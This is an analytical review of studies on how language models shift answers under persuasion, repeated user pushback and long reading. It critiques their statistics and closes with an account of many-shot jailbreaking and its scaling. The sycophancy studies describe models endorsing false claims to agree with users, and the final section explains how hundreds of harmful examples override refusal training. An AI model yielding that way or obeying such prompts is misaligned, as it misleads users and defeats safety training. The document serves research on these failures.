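After reading, Grok 4 changed its stated belief on 27.2% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4 on 18.4%, GPT-5 on 13.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 13.0%, DeepSeek V3.1 on 12.2% and GPT-OSS-120B on 6.7%. Web research had less effect, with rates of change ranging from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4. Geng and colleagues think this is because research agents collect short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

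The size of the shift varied widely between works. Grok 4 changed 51.0% of its answers after reading Scruton's *Conservatism*, but 13.7% after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. On average, it changed about 34% of its answers after the conservative works and 20% after the progressive ones. The models began with mostly progressive answers, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

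Grok 4 changed an average of 27.2% of its answers after reading text placed in its context. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the study's first author, Jiayi Geng, begins by saying that the model changed more than a quarter of its answers after being "trained on" conservative philosophy, but the experiment involved no training and the average includes the progressive works. The reported figure for GPT-5 is 13.5%, but the fourteen rates listed for it in the paper's appendix average 10.4%.

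### Longer conversations and longer extracts

Geng and colleagues asked whether shifts grow as a conversation gets longer, and tested GPT-5 and Claude after two to ten rounds of persuasion by information or empathy. The models' stated beliefs moved early and then levelled off, but their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on.

They also gave four models extracts of 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens from two conservative and two progressive works. With the conservative works, the percentage of changed answers generally kept rising as the extract got longer. With the progressive works, a shift appeared either early or not at all.

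Two effects grow with length, the shift in behaviour during persuasion and the shift in stated belief after conservative reading. Accumulation would produce both, but the growing shift in behaviour could also arise if models had the same chance of switching at each step and kept their new position once they had adopted it. The reading comparison has no control of equal length, so the growing shift in belief may come partly from the longer context. The four works had also already produced visible shifts, so they are a poor guide to the effect of an average book.

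### Deleting the most relevant sentences

Geng and colleagues then asked whether a few passages on each topic caused the shifts. For each survey topic, they found the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences in a work that were closest in meaning, using an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. They ran one test with those sentences blanked out and another with only those sentences. The tests covered six works, ten topics and two models, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1.

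Blanking out sentences had no consistent effect. With the conservative works, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers on the ten topics, both when the text was intact and when 200 sentences were blanked out. With the progressive works, its rate rose from 70.0% to 83.3% with 100 sentences blanked out, but fell to 53.4% with 200. DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7% on conservative works and rose from 10.0% to 27.8% on progressive ones. Each percentage is based on about 30 answers, so a single changed answer moves it by more than three points.

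From this, Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come from the broad framing of a whole work and not from specific information. The first half of the test is compatible with that, since a model that has read most of a conservative book can guess what its author would say about gun control, whether or not the relevant sentence is there. However, a long political book repeats its arguments many times, and 200 sentences are a small part of it. The embedding model also selects sentences by subject, not by how persuasive they are.

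The second half of the test supports the conclusion less well. For Grok 4, ten sentences from a conservative work produced a shift of 76.7%, and fifty produced 90.0%, the same as the full text. Geng and colleagues nevertheless write that the selected sentences alone produced less change than the full text. The Grok 4 results are hard to reconcile with an influence that needs the whole text to build up.

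### Would the answers have changed anyway?

Random sampling alone will change some answers. If a model chooses one side with probability p, two separate answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.95 that is 9.5%, and for p = 0.70 it is 42%. A shift rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often answers change when the same question is simply asked again. Geng and colleagues report no control for this.

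The problem is worse for the debates, because they used only dilemmas on which two models disagreed. Some of those disagreements may have arisen because a model happened to give its less usual answer the first time. It would then tend to change its answer later even without hearing an argument. GPT-OSS-120B changed between 22.8% and 24.4% of its answers in debate and under all five techniques. Such similar rates could mean that every approach worked equally well, or that many of the changes were ordinary variation.

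The paper's significance tests can't show that the shifts are more than random variation. For four models, they compare the average shift rate after reading with zero, but a shift rate can't be negative, so any random changes will put the average above zero. AIhub nevertheless cites p-values below 0.05 as a sign that the shifts "are not noise". The direction of the changes is better evidence, because answers consistently moved towards the politics of whatever the model had read, and random variation would not do that.

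The research condition also gives a rough upper limit on the noise, though it wasn't designed to. On the same 51 questions, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers and Grok 4 changed 10.8%. Unless web research made answers unusually stable, ordinary variation should be no larger than these rates. If that holds, more than half of Grok 4's 27.2% change rate after reading is a real effect of the text.

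The same comparison casts doubt on the behavioural results. Reading and research produced almost identical changes in behaviour: 10.1% and 9.9% for GPT-5, 25.6% and 23.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 23.3% and 24.7% for Grok 4. Research changed the models' stated views much less than reading did, so an equal effect on behaviour would be odd. Variation in the actions, or in GPT-5-mini's judgments of them, may account for much of the measured change.

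In a pilot for Temkit's experiment on yes-or-no verdicts, 95.9% of repeated answers matched the majority answer for that item, so two fresh answers to the same item would differ at most about 8% of the time. Answers about moral dilemmas are probably less stable than verdicts on the code reviews and meals in that study.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) use a fuller control in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They asked each factual question 20 times on its own and 20 times after about 10,000 tokens of invented words. They then resampled the answers given without the added text to estimate how much change chance alone would produce, and subtracted that estimate from the change they observed. The invented words changed GPT-5.5's overall accuracy by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of four tests. On a test of difficult science questions, though, its chance of answering an individual question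 correctly moved by an average of 4.9 points, up for some questions and down for others. The average for Mistral Large 3 was 11.3 points. Text that contains no argument can therefore change a model's answers more than re-asking the question does.

### What a shift rate leaves out

A binary shift rate counts a move from 49% to 51% agreement the same as a move from 5% to 95%, and it ignores the direction of the change. After Grok 4 read Marx's *Capital*, it changed 27.5% of its choices (14 of 51), but its average agreement score moved by only −0.1 on the 100-point scale. After it read Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, it changed 47.1% of its choices and its average score moved by 54.7.

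After reading each of the progressive works, Grok 4 changed between 13.7% and 27.5% of its choices, but its average agreement never moved by more than 1.2 points. Individual shifts may have cancelled out, or the model may have switched sides on questions where it was already near the middle. Either way, some conservative works had a large influence on the agreement scores, while the progressive ones had almost no net influence. The headline rate of 27.2% hides this difference.

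Random variation also raises the average change in agreement scores after debate, because Geng and colleagues score a change as positive when it moves away from the model's initial side. Suppose a model's ratings on some dilemma average 50, but its first rating is 70. Even if the debate has no effect, its next rating will on average be 20 points lower, and the scoring counts this as 20 points of persuasion. An unknown part of GPT-5's average change of 29.2 points after debate comes from this variation.

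Even a precise measurement of a model's current answer is not enough to predict how it will respond to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future*, a 2026 paper on nine models, compares several ways of bringing a model to the same prediction, such as showing it a series of outcomes, summarising them, or stating a rate. Models that started from the same prediction could respond differently to the same new evidence. Two models that both still answer "no" after ten rounds may therefore differ in how easily an eleventh would move them.

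Geng and colleagues took all their measurements immediately after the debate or reading, so their experiment can't reveal a sleeper effect. They note that they did not study how long the shifts last. They also looked only at answers and actions, and left the models' internal representations for later work.

### One persuasive paragraph or four

*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) includes the neutral-length control that the reading experiment lacks. The researchers tested eleven models that accept both images and text, using 920 multiple-choice questions about photographs that every model had at first answered correctly. For each question, they chose a plausible wrong answer and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write text arguing for it. The text relied on insistence, apparent logic, claimed expertise or emotion, an approach partly inspired by Xu and colleagues.

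One round of this text reduced average accuracy from 100% to 51.7%, and after four rounds it was 40.5%. To find out why, the researchers ran three versions of the conversation with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o. In the first, every round contained a new persuasive paragraph. In the second, only the opening round contained a persuasive paragraph, and later rounds contained neutral paragraphs of similar length. In the third, every paragraph was neutral. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

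| Model and condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B: persuasion every round | 64.4 | 59.8 | 57.8 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B: persuasion in round 1 only | 64.3 | 63.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B: neutral text only | 97.8 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o: persuasion every round | 69.9 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o: persuasion in round 1 only | 70.1 | 69.3 | 68.9 | 68.7 |
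| GPT-4o: neutral text only | 99.2 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 97.0 |

Most of the drop in both models' scores was immediate, and repetition added a little. By round four, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored nearly 34 points lower with a single early persuasive paragraph than with neutral text, and three more persuasive paragraphs lowered its score by another 5. For GPT-4o, the corresponding drops were about 28 and 2 points.

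Once a model adopted the target answer, the researchers stopped persuading it on that question and counted its answer as wrong from then on. Accuracy therefore could not rise, and the results don't show whether a model would have recovered during the neutral rounds. The rule also makes later paragraphs look weaker than they might be, because the questions on which the model was easiest to persuade drop out first.

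In the neutral conversations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 2.6 points and GPT-4o lost 2.2 between rounds one and four, because each round was another chance to make a mistake. In the conversations with one early paragraph, they lost 2.8 and 1.4 points over the same rounds. There is no sign here that the early paragraph became more influential as neutral text followed it.

Persuasion may still have had some cumulative effect where answers stayed correct. In a separate analysis of another model, InternVL3-8B, confidence in the right answer fell even on questions where the model resisted persuasion. The share of questions on which it gave the right answer a probability above 99% dropped from 84.9% before persuasion to 38.8% after four rounds. Zhang, Ding and colleagues did not report how much of that drop would have occurred with neutral text.

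Four paragraphs are also much shorter than ten rounds of debate or 80,000 tokens of a book. Running the same three conditions with the conservative works at each of the three lengths would show whether the rise Geng and colleagues observed came from the arguments or the amount of text.

### The same sentence in a new and an existing conversation

The effect of a push can also depend on what came before it, even when the earlier turns contain no argument. In September 2026, Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven recent models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience. It has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later, such as $11 now or $30 in a week. The answers yield a discount rate, k, in the formula

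value today = later sum ÷ (1 + k × days of delay)

so a higher k means less patience. The models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and each answered the questionnaire 30 times per condition.

A sentence telling the model to think of itself as under pressure raised k by a factor of 2.8 in a fresh context. When the sentence came after the model had completed the questionnaire once, k rose to 12.6 times its level in the first set of answers. The effect was about 4.5 times as large in the existing conversation as in the fresh one (95% interval 3.5 to 5.7). The model became less patient in 87% of the 209 paired conversations and more patient in 1.4%.

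The changes in k are large as multiples, but their effect on the underlying choices is less dramatic. At the start, the most patient models had a median k of 0.0003 and the least patient 0.006. At a k of 0.006, $30 in a week is worth about $28.80 today. Multiplying that k by 12.6 lowers the value to about $19.60, still more than $11.

Ozer and Nti think the models took the repeated questionnaire as a request for different answers. That is plausible, but none of their five conditions repeated the questionnaire without the sentence about pressure, so some of the extra effect may come from being asked twice. The experiment also concerns preferences about money, not belief in a claim. It shows that the effect of a push depends on context, but it adds only one turn, so it doesn't show accumulation over many turns. Any test that asks a question, applies persuasion and asks again in the same conversation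 has a similar problem, because repeating the question may itself change the answer. Asking it in discarded copies of the conversation avoids this.

### Models released in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment by Geng and colleagues on models released in 2026, but several studies cover parts of it. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tests whether one model can persuade another to change its verdict over several turns. On yes-or-no items from WildGuard, a safety dataset, GPT-5.4 succeeded 68.7% of the time against other models and 49.5% against itself. Claude Opus succeeded 45.9% of the time against other models and 61.5% against itself. Persuasion evidently still causes large shifts, and these still depend on which models are paired.

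*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports equally uneven results. With Gemini 3.1 as the persuader, the estimated effect in one setting was 0.67 on Gemma 4-31B and almost exactly zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the interval for Sonnet was wide (−0.25 to 0.24). Gemma was the easiest model to persuade in that setting, but in another it moved in the opposite direction, with an effect of −0.30.

Neither study shows whether the influence grows with length. Temkit tested this on twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, by filling the context with earlier verdicts that mostly went one way. These histories moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five turns had the same effect as fifty. The shift was roughly twice as large on items where the model was already uncertain. The earlier verdicts were not arguments, so a series of new reasons could still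 have a cumulative effect.

*ContextEcho* (2026) found a similar pattern in long coding sessions, measuring how far models drift from their usual way of responding. The drift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly after that.

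## If a model resists the first challenge, does it give way later?

Early tests of whether a model stands by its answer usually stopped after one challenge. According to *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), models in the 2023 FlipFlop experiment often dropped correct answers after a trivial objection from the user. A single challenge can't show whether a model that keeps its answer would also keep it after a second or a tenth. Later experiments on sycophancy, in which a model sides with the user at the expense of accuracy, keep challenging the model after it refuses to change its answer.

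### Three pushes on 200 questions

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each conversation opened with one of 200 questions, and the user then pushed three times for a target answer, which was wrong whenever the question had a known answer. The user first said they were "pretty sure" of the target, then that they kept "coming back to" it, and finally asked the model to confirm it plainly. In one condition, plain repetition, the pushes contained only these sentences. In 12 others, each push began with an extra sentence, such as a claim to twenty years of expertise or an expression of despair.

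The main analysis covers 18,631 conversations in which the model did not favour the target before the first push and two judging models agreed on the labels. In 2,453 of them, or 13.2%, the model endorsed the target in its last reply. Of these adoptions, 84.0% began at the first push, 9.3% at the second and 6.6% at the third.

The type of question made a large difference.

| Task | Example of a target answer | Adopted in the last reply |
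|---|---|---|
| Facts | The capital of France is Lyon | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles, one clue refutes the target | The Swede's colour is red | 6.4% |
| Quantities nobody has measured | A galaxy has exactly 49 billion stars | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | Abortion should be legal in essentially all circumstances | 13.1% |
| Logic puzzles, 4 to 16 clues needed | The Dane owns the dog | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | A warm bath rather than a slow walk | 77.0% |

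Yang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts adoption from the task, the language model and the type of pressure. Its fit was 0.523, where 0 means it predicts no better than the overall adoption rate. Leaving out the task lowered the fit by 0.485, compared with 0.139 for the language model and 0.009 for the type of pressure. Plain repetition led to adoption in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more than fallacious arguments (12.9%) or emotional appeals (13.2%).

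The puzzle results suggest that the task matters because models give way more often when they have trouble working out the answer. For each puzzle, a program calculated the smallest number of clues that together rule out the target. Models adopted the target in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough and in 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. On the harder puzzle questions, they gave way in 3.5% of conversations about questions they could reliably solve and in 35.5% about questions they could not. Having stated the correct answer gave a model little protection if it usually got the question wrong, and it still adopted the target in 38.6% of those conversations.

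Yang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning. On the harder puzzle questions, adoption fell to zero, from 19.2% for Claude and 12.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna, although a few of Claude's longest problems exceeded the limit on reply length and were dropped. On personal choices, Claude's rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's barely changed, from 91.0% to 89.6%. Much of the yielding on hard problems therefore looks more like a model with no verified answer following a confident user than like resistance wearing down.

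### From shares to hazards

The three shares show when adoptions happened, but not how likely a model was to give way at each push if it had resisted until then (the hazard).

| Push | Conversations still holding out | First adoptions | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18,631 | about 2,061 | 11% |
| Second | about 16,570 | about 228 | 1.4% |
| Third | about 16,342 | about 162 | 1.0% |

These hazards omit adoptions that the model later withdrew, because all 2,453 conversations they count ended with the target. In conversations with complete labels, models endorsed the target after the first or second push 2,785 times and dropped it by the last reply in 573 of those cases. On questions with a known answer, only 23% of withdrawals restored that answer. Even if all 573 withdrawn adoptions had begun at the second push, the hazard there would be about 5%, less than half the hazard at the first.

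The omission can matter more for individual models. On the harder puzzle questions, GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the target at some point in 59.8% of conversations but ended with it in 12.5%, so the pooled pattern may not describe that model.

Personal choices also distort the pooled hazards. They account for about 1,312 of the 2,453 adoptions but only 1,704 of the conversations, and for every model at least 92% of these adoptions began at the first push. Agreeing with a user about a personal choice, such as taking a warm bath, is also hardly a failure of resistance.

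| Conversations | Hazard at the first push | Average hazard at the second and third |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11% | 1.2% |
| Personal choices | 75% | 3.5% |
| Everything else | 4.6% | 1.1% |

Without personal choices, the hazard falls about fourfold instead of ninefold, and about two thirds of adoptions come at the first push.

### How a hazard can fall when nothing changes

The remaining fall may come from differences between questions. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 questions have a hazard of 60% at every push, and the other 800 have a hazard of zero. At the first push, the model gives way on 120 questions, so the pooled hazard is 12%. Only 80 of the remaining 880 questions are susceptible, and the model gives way on 48 of them at the second push, a pooled hazard of 5.5%. At the third push it gives way on about 19 of the remaining 832, or 2.3%. The pooled hazard falls by about four fifths even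 though the hazard for each question stays the same.

The table compares this with a second case, in which every push weakens the model's resistance on the susceptible items.

| Push | Constant: susceptible items | Constant: all items | Weakening: susceptible items | Weakening: all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 12% | 60% | 12% |
| Second | 60% | 5.5% | 70% | 6.4% |
| Third | 60% | 2.3% | 80% | 2.3% |

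The weakening is real accumulation, but it barely shows in the pooled hazard. The low hazards at the second and third push in Yang's experiment are therefore compatible with accumulation on some questions, no change, or growing resistance. Adoption rates ranged from 1.3% on facts to 77.0% on personal choices, so the items differ enough for this to matter.

If each item's hazard stays constant, selection can lower the pooled hazard but can't raise it, because the most susceptible items leave first. A rising pooled hazard is therefore more informative than a falling one, because it means that something changed between pushes, possibly the pushes themselves.

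Late adoptions can mislead in the opposite direction. As in the earlier example of repeated chances, a constant hazard of 5% per push leads to adoption within ten pushes in 40% of conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In those conversations, the first adoption comes at push 5.1 on average, so a reader of only those transcripts would see a model that typically resists four times and then yields.

### Ten rounds of the same disagreement

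Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report such late flips in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*. They gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions about patients, selected the 216 it answered correctly, and then repeated one message for ten rounds. Four of the five kinds of message only told the model that it was wrong, sometimes adding that the speaker was a physician or that other physicians agreed. The fifth named a particular wrong answer. The table adds the average round in which answers would first flip if those that had not yet flipped had the same chance of flipping in every round, given the share that flipped.

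| Message | Flipped within ten rounds | Average round of first flip | Expected with a constant hazard | Wrong after round ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare disagreement | 22.7% | 4.61 | 5.3 | 13.4% |
| From a physician | 9.7% | 5.95 | 5.4 | 6.9% |
| From a senior physician | 8.3% | 4.50 | 5.4 | 6.0% |
| Other physicians agree | 15.7% | 5.15 | 5.4 | 13.9% |
| Names a wrong answer | 16.0% | 4.58 | 5.4 | 15.9% |

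Zhu and colleagues note that the first flip typically comes around rounds 4 to 6 and conclude that continued pressure can gradually weaken a correct decision. But the average would also fall around there if a decision that had held so far were equally likely to flip in every round. Four of the five averages are earlier than that constant rate predicts, and the exception is based on only about 21 flips. The averages are therefore not evidence of weakening, but they don't rule it out, because the decisions that are easiest to overturn tend to flip early, which lowers the average and could mask weakening.

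In a separate experiment in the same paper, a user told GPT-4o once that it was wrong and named another option, without giving reasons. The model abandoned a correct answer in 1.2% of 864 trials. If ten such challenges each had the same independent chance of success, the model would give way in about 11% of conversations. Because the 1.2% rate is based on only about ten flips, the figure for ten challenges could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%. The observed 16.0% is within that range, so the repeated chances to flip could account for all of it.

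### Why the two experiments look so different

The hazard, meaning the chance that a model that has held out so far gives way at the next push, seems roughly flat in the clinical experiment but drops sharply after the first push in Yang's. The number of pushes explains part of the contrast. With a small constant hazard, the average first flip comes just before round 5.5 in a ten-round conversation and just before round 2 in a three-round one. "Round 4 to 6" is therefore not as late as it sounds in a ten-round conversation. Adoptions in Yang's experiment came at push 1.2 on average, which is early even for three pushes.

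The tasks also differ. The clinical questions all have a correct answer, while over half of the adoptions in Yang's experiment come from personal choices. Excluding those choices narrows the gap but does not close it.

A difference in counting explains a little more. Zhu and colleagues count the first departure from the original answer even if the model soon returns to it, whereas the timing shares from Yang's experiment include only adoptions that lasted to the end. Under bare disagreement, 22.7% of the clinical answers flipped but only 13.4% were wrong after round ten. When the message named a wrong answer, however, the two figures were almost equal, so temporary flips can't explain why the average first flip still came at round 4.58.

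GPT-4o is older than the models in Yang's experiment, but age alone is a poor explanation. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested six older models with up to four persuasive messages about yes-or-no questions. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again but kept it and the answer out of the continuing conversation, so the repetition could not affect later replies. The smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, made 82.5% of its changes at the first message.

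The shape of the hazard differs between models even without persuasion. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a task in which a model must wait without eating. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was nearly flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave in mostly during the first two or three simulated minutes, and Llama 3.1-8B's hazard peaked early and again after minute 14. A flat hazard may therefore be a trait of particular models. Nobody seems to have tested GPT-4o and the 2026 models with the same ten pushes on the same questions, which would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

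### What the turn of the first flip leaves out

Several benchmarks measure resistance by the average turn at which a model gives way. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which tests 17 models in five-turn conversations. Its Turn of Flip is the average turn at which a model first departs from the expected position, and its Number of Flips is how often the model changes sides.

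The average turn at which a model gives way doesn't show how likely it is to give way at each turn. A model that flips at turn 1 in half of its conversations and at turn 5 in the rest has an average of 3, and so does a model that always flips at turn 3. The average can also combine how often a model gives way with how soon. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini averaged 5.3 on one dataset, although there were only four persuasive messages, because a conversation in which the model never changed its answer counted as 6.

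SYCON Bench's debate setting comes closest to a clean test of this question, because the user repeats the same disagreement four times without giving a reason. As in Yang's results, models differ sharply in how they respond to the first disagreement. Among conversations where the model began on its assigned side, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed on that side after the first disagreement in 14.5%, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did so in 99.0%.

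The other two settings use a different tactic at each turn. When the subject is a stereotype, the user cites personal experience at turn 2, other people's experience at turn 3, a study or news report at turn 4 and innate traits at turn 5. If a model gives way at turn 4, the cause might be the accumulated pressure or the appeal to evidence. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, objects that SYCON Bench assigns each reply a single label, so it misses a model that gradually becomes more accommodating without changing sides.

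Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, avoids the averaging problem. Li and colleagues applied it to nine models that faced up to eight challenges after a correct answer. They estimated the hazard at each round and treated conversations without an error as censored, meaning that the model held out for at least eight rounds. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the hazards, the chance of holding out through round t is

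(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

In the held-out test, the model failed in 88 of 140 conversations, at round 5.7 on average. If it had been equally likely to fail in each round it reached, the average would have been about 3.9, and selection would have made it earlier still. This is some of the better evidence that the risk of failure can rise over a conversation. However, the eight challenges used different tactics, from open-ended doubt to appeals to experts, so some of the later ones may just have been more persuasive.

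Li and colleagues also report that "cumulative drift" protects models. Cumulative drift is the running total of how much the meaning of the user's messages changes from one to the next. The total grows with every message, so longer conversations will tend to have more drift whether or not drift protects the model. This problem is most serious in the analyses that use one summary of drift per conversation. The paper also reports a median survival of only 4.2 rounds for the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

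### Twenty-five turns of new arguments

Earlier benchmarks used short conversations. TRUTH DECAY (2025) used multiple-choice dialogues, and SYCON Bench stopped after four follow-ups. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) continued for up to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was sure of a false claim and wrote a new one-sentence argument after reading each reply. Each of the 200 questions contained a false premise, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight, or a stereotype. A conversation ended when the model being tested stated the claim as a general truth in its own voice.

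Tang and colleagues report the total share of collapses by turns 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. The table shows the average hazard per push calculated from these figures, meaning the chance that a model collapses at a given push if it has not already collapsed. It excludes questions on which the model did not state the correct position before the first push.

| Model and type of claim | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–25 |
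|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, false premise | 15.0% | 32.2% | 10.6% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, false premise | 14.1% | 13.7% | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, false premise | 12.1% | 8.1% | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, false premise | 6.5% | 6.0% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stereotype | 12.4% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, stereotype | 8.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stereotype | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
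| GPT-5.6 Terra, stereotype | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

In most cases, the chance that a model gives way at the next push, given that it has held out so far, falls as the pushes continue. Selection would predict this, because the least resistant answers give way early. In two cases the chance rises at first. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave way on 45 of 94 false premises during the first four pushes, then on 42 of the remaining 49 during the next five. GPT-5.6 Terra held out on all 100 stereotypes through the first four pushes and gave way on ten during the next five. If its chance of giving way had been the same at each of the nine pushes, all ten would have come in the last five only about three times in a thousand.

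Selection can't produce either rise, but accumulation or better arguments could. Every push was a new argument from a user model with access to which arguments had failed, so later arguments may have been better chosen and could have worked just as well at the start. With this adaptive user, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of the false premises by turn 5, compared with 20% with SYCON Bench's fixed script. Replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with a weaker model in the user's role lowered the total share of collapses by turn 25 from 92% to 75%.

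The small hazards in the last column are uncertain because the judge can also make a mistake on each reply. If it wrongly declared a collapse in 1% of replies, those errors alone would end 21% of conversations over 24 pushes. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

A small chance of giving way at each turn, if real, still adds up over many turns. GPT-5.6 Terra gave way on none of the stereotypes by turn 5 and on 20% by turn 25.

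### Measuring the hazard within one item

Testing for accumulation requires comparing each item with itself across pushes. An experimenter could run the same item hundreds of times with identical pushes and calculate the hazard at each push, which is the share of remaining runs in which the model gives way. Selection would still have some effect because sampled replies vary, and runs in which the model happened to defend its first answer firmly would last longer than runs in which it hedged.

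A scripted history removes this selection problem because no item leaves the sample. The experimenter writes replies in which the model refuses after every push, then measures the probability of the target answer after one push, two pushes and so on, using copies of the conversation that are later discarded. If the probability keeps rising on the same item with the same message, but doesn't rise in a control of equal length, the effects of the pushes are accumulating. The scripted refusals may themselves make the model more consistent, so the test measures the combined effect of the pushes and the refusals. Jailbreak studies that count successes by turn have the same selection problem. An experimenter could also adapt the script to compare bunched pushes with spaced ones.

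Models probably differ in how they respond as pressure builds. *Beyond Sycophancy* includes an experiment in which a model judges a moral dilemma, reads arguments from three other copies of itself, and judges again. The probability Phi-4 gave its first answer rose by 0.25 when all three copies supported that answer and by 0.18 when one opposed it, but fell by 0.09 when two opposed it and by 0.36 when all three did. GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max gained confidence even with two opponents and one ally, and lost it only when all three opposed them. The arguments arrived together, so the experiment doesn't test repeated pushes. If repeated pushes work in a similar way, Phi-4's hazard of giving way would climb steadily, while GPT-5.4's would stay close to zero for several pushes and then jump.

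## How can influence build up while the answer stays the same?

To detect hidden accumulation, researchers have to measure the probability of the target answer as well as the answer the model gives. They have done this in most detail for many-shot prompting, which places dozens or hundreds of example exchanges in the context before the real question. Each example, or "shot", pairs a request with a reply, and the replies all follow a pattern that the model normally would not.

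### From 5 examples to 256

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts whose example replies show an assistant doing what its developers trained it not to do. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to act against that training. The researchers used harmful requests, yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions answered with insults. On Claude 2.0, five examples did not work at all, while 256 worked consistently.

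"Consistently" here still allows for failures, since a prompt with 205 examples succeeded in 61% of cases for requests involving deception. The success rate on harmful requests was still rising at the longest prompts tested, at nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to change the answers of all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

Anyone who had stopped at five examples would have concluded that Claude 2.0 was immune. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the log-probability of particular harmful replies, which can reveal a change while success is still too rare to observe. It followed a smooth curve, with no jump at the point where harmful replies became common:

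average negative log-probability of the reply = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples. The negative log-probability is zero when the model is certain to give the reply, and it grows as the reply becomes less likely. C sets how unlikely the reply is when there are few examples, and the exponent α sets how quickly further examples make the reply more likely. K is the value the negative log-probability would approach with an unlimited number of examples, so if K is above zero, the probability has a ceiling below 100%.

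This kind of relationship is called a power law. When K is zero, each doubling of n multiplies the negative log-probability by the same fraction. The table applies the formula to an invented one-word answer, with K set to zero.

| Examples | Negative log-probability (C = 8, α = 0.5) | Probability | Probability if C = 16 | Probability if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
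| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% | 37% | 1.0% |

The value in the second column halves each time the number of examples quadruples. The probability in the third column seems to rise suddenly from near zero. With one example, a tester who asked the question 100 times would have a 97% chance of never seeing the target answer.

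The negative log-probability of a reply adds up over all its tokens, so for a paragraph it can reach the hundreds even when the model readily writes other harmful paragraphs. Changes in this total show whether the model is moving towards such replies, but the total can't be converted into a success rate.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve in six tests of logic, trivia and common sense, where the examples showed how to do the task. They suggest that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanisms as harmless in-context learning. In a simplified mathematical model, they showed that two versions of a known copying mechanism, the induction head, would produce power laws. They did not test whether real models use these mechanisms. The shared curve is suggestive, but quite different processes can follow power laws. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models also learned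 faster from examples on many tasks, which fits the idea that the attack relies on a general ability.

### Why safety training moved the curve without flattening it

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests by showing them good replies and rewarding the replies that people prefer. Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during both kinds of training. C went up, so harmful replies became less likely when there were no examples or only a few. The exponent did not fall, so adding examples still strengthened the attack at the same rate as before.

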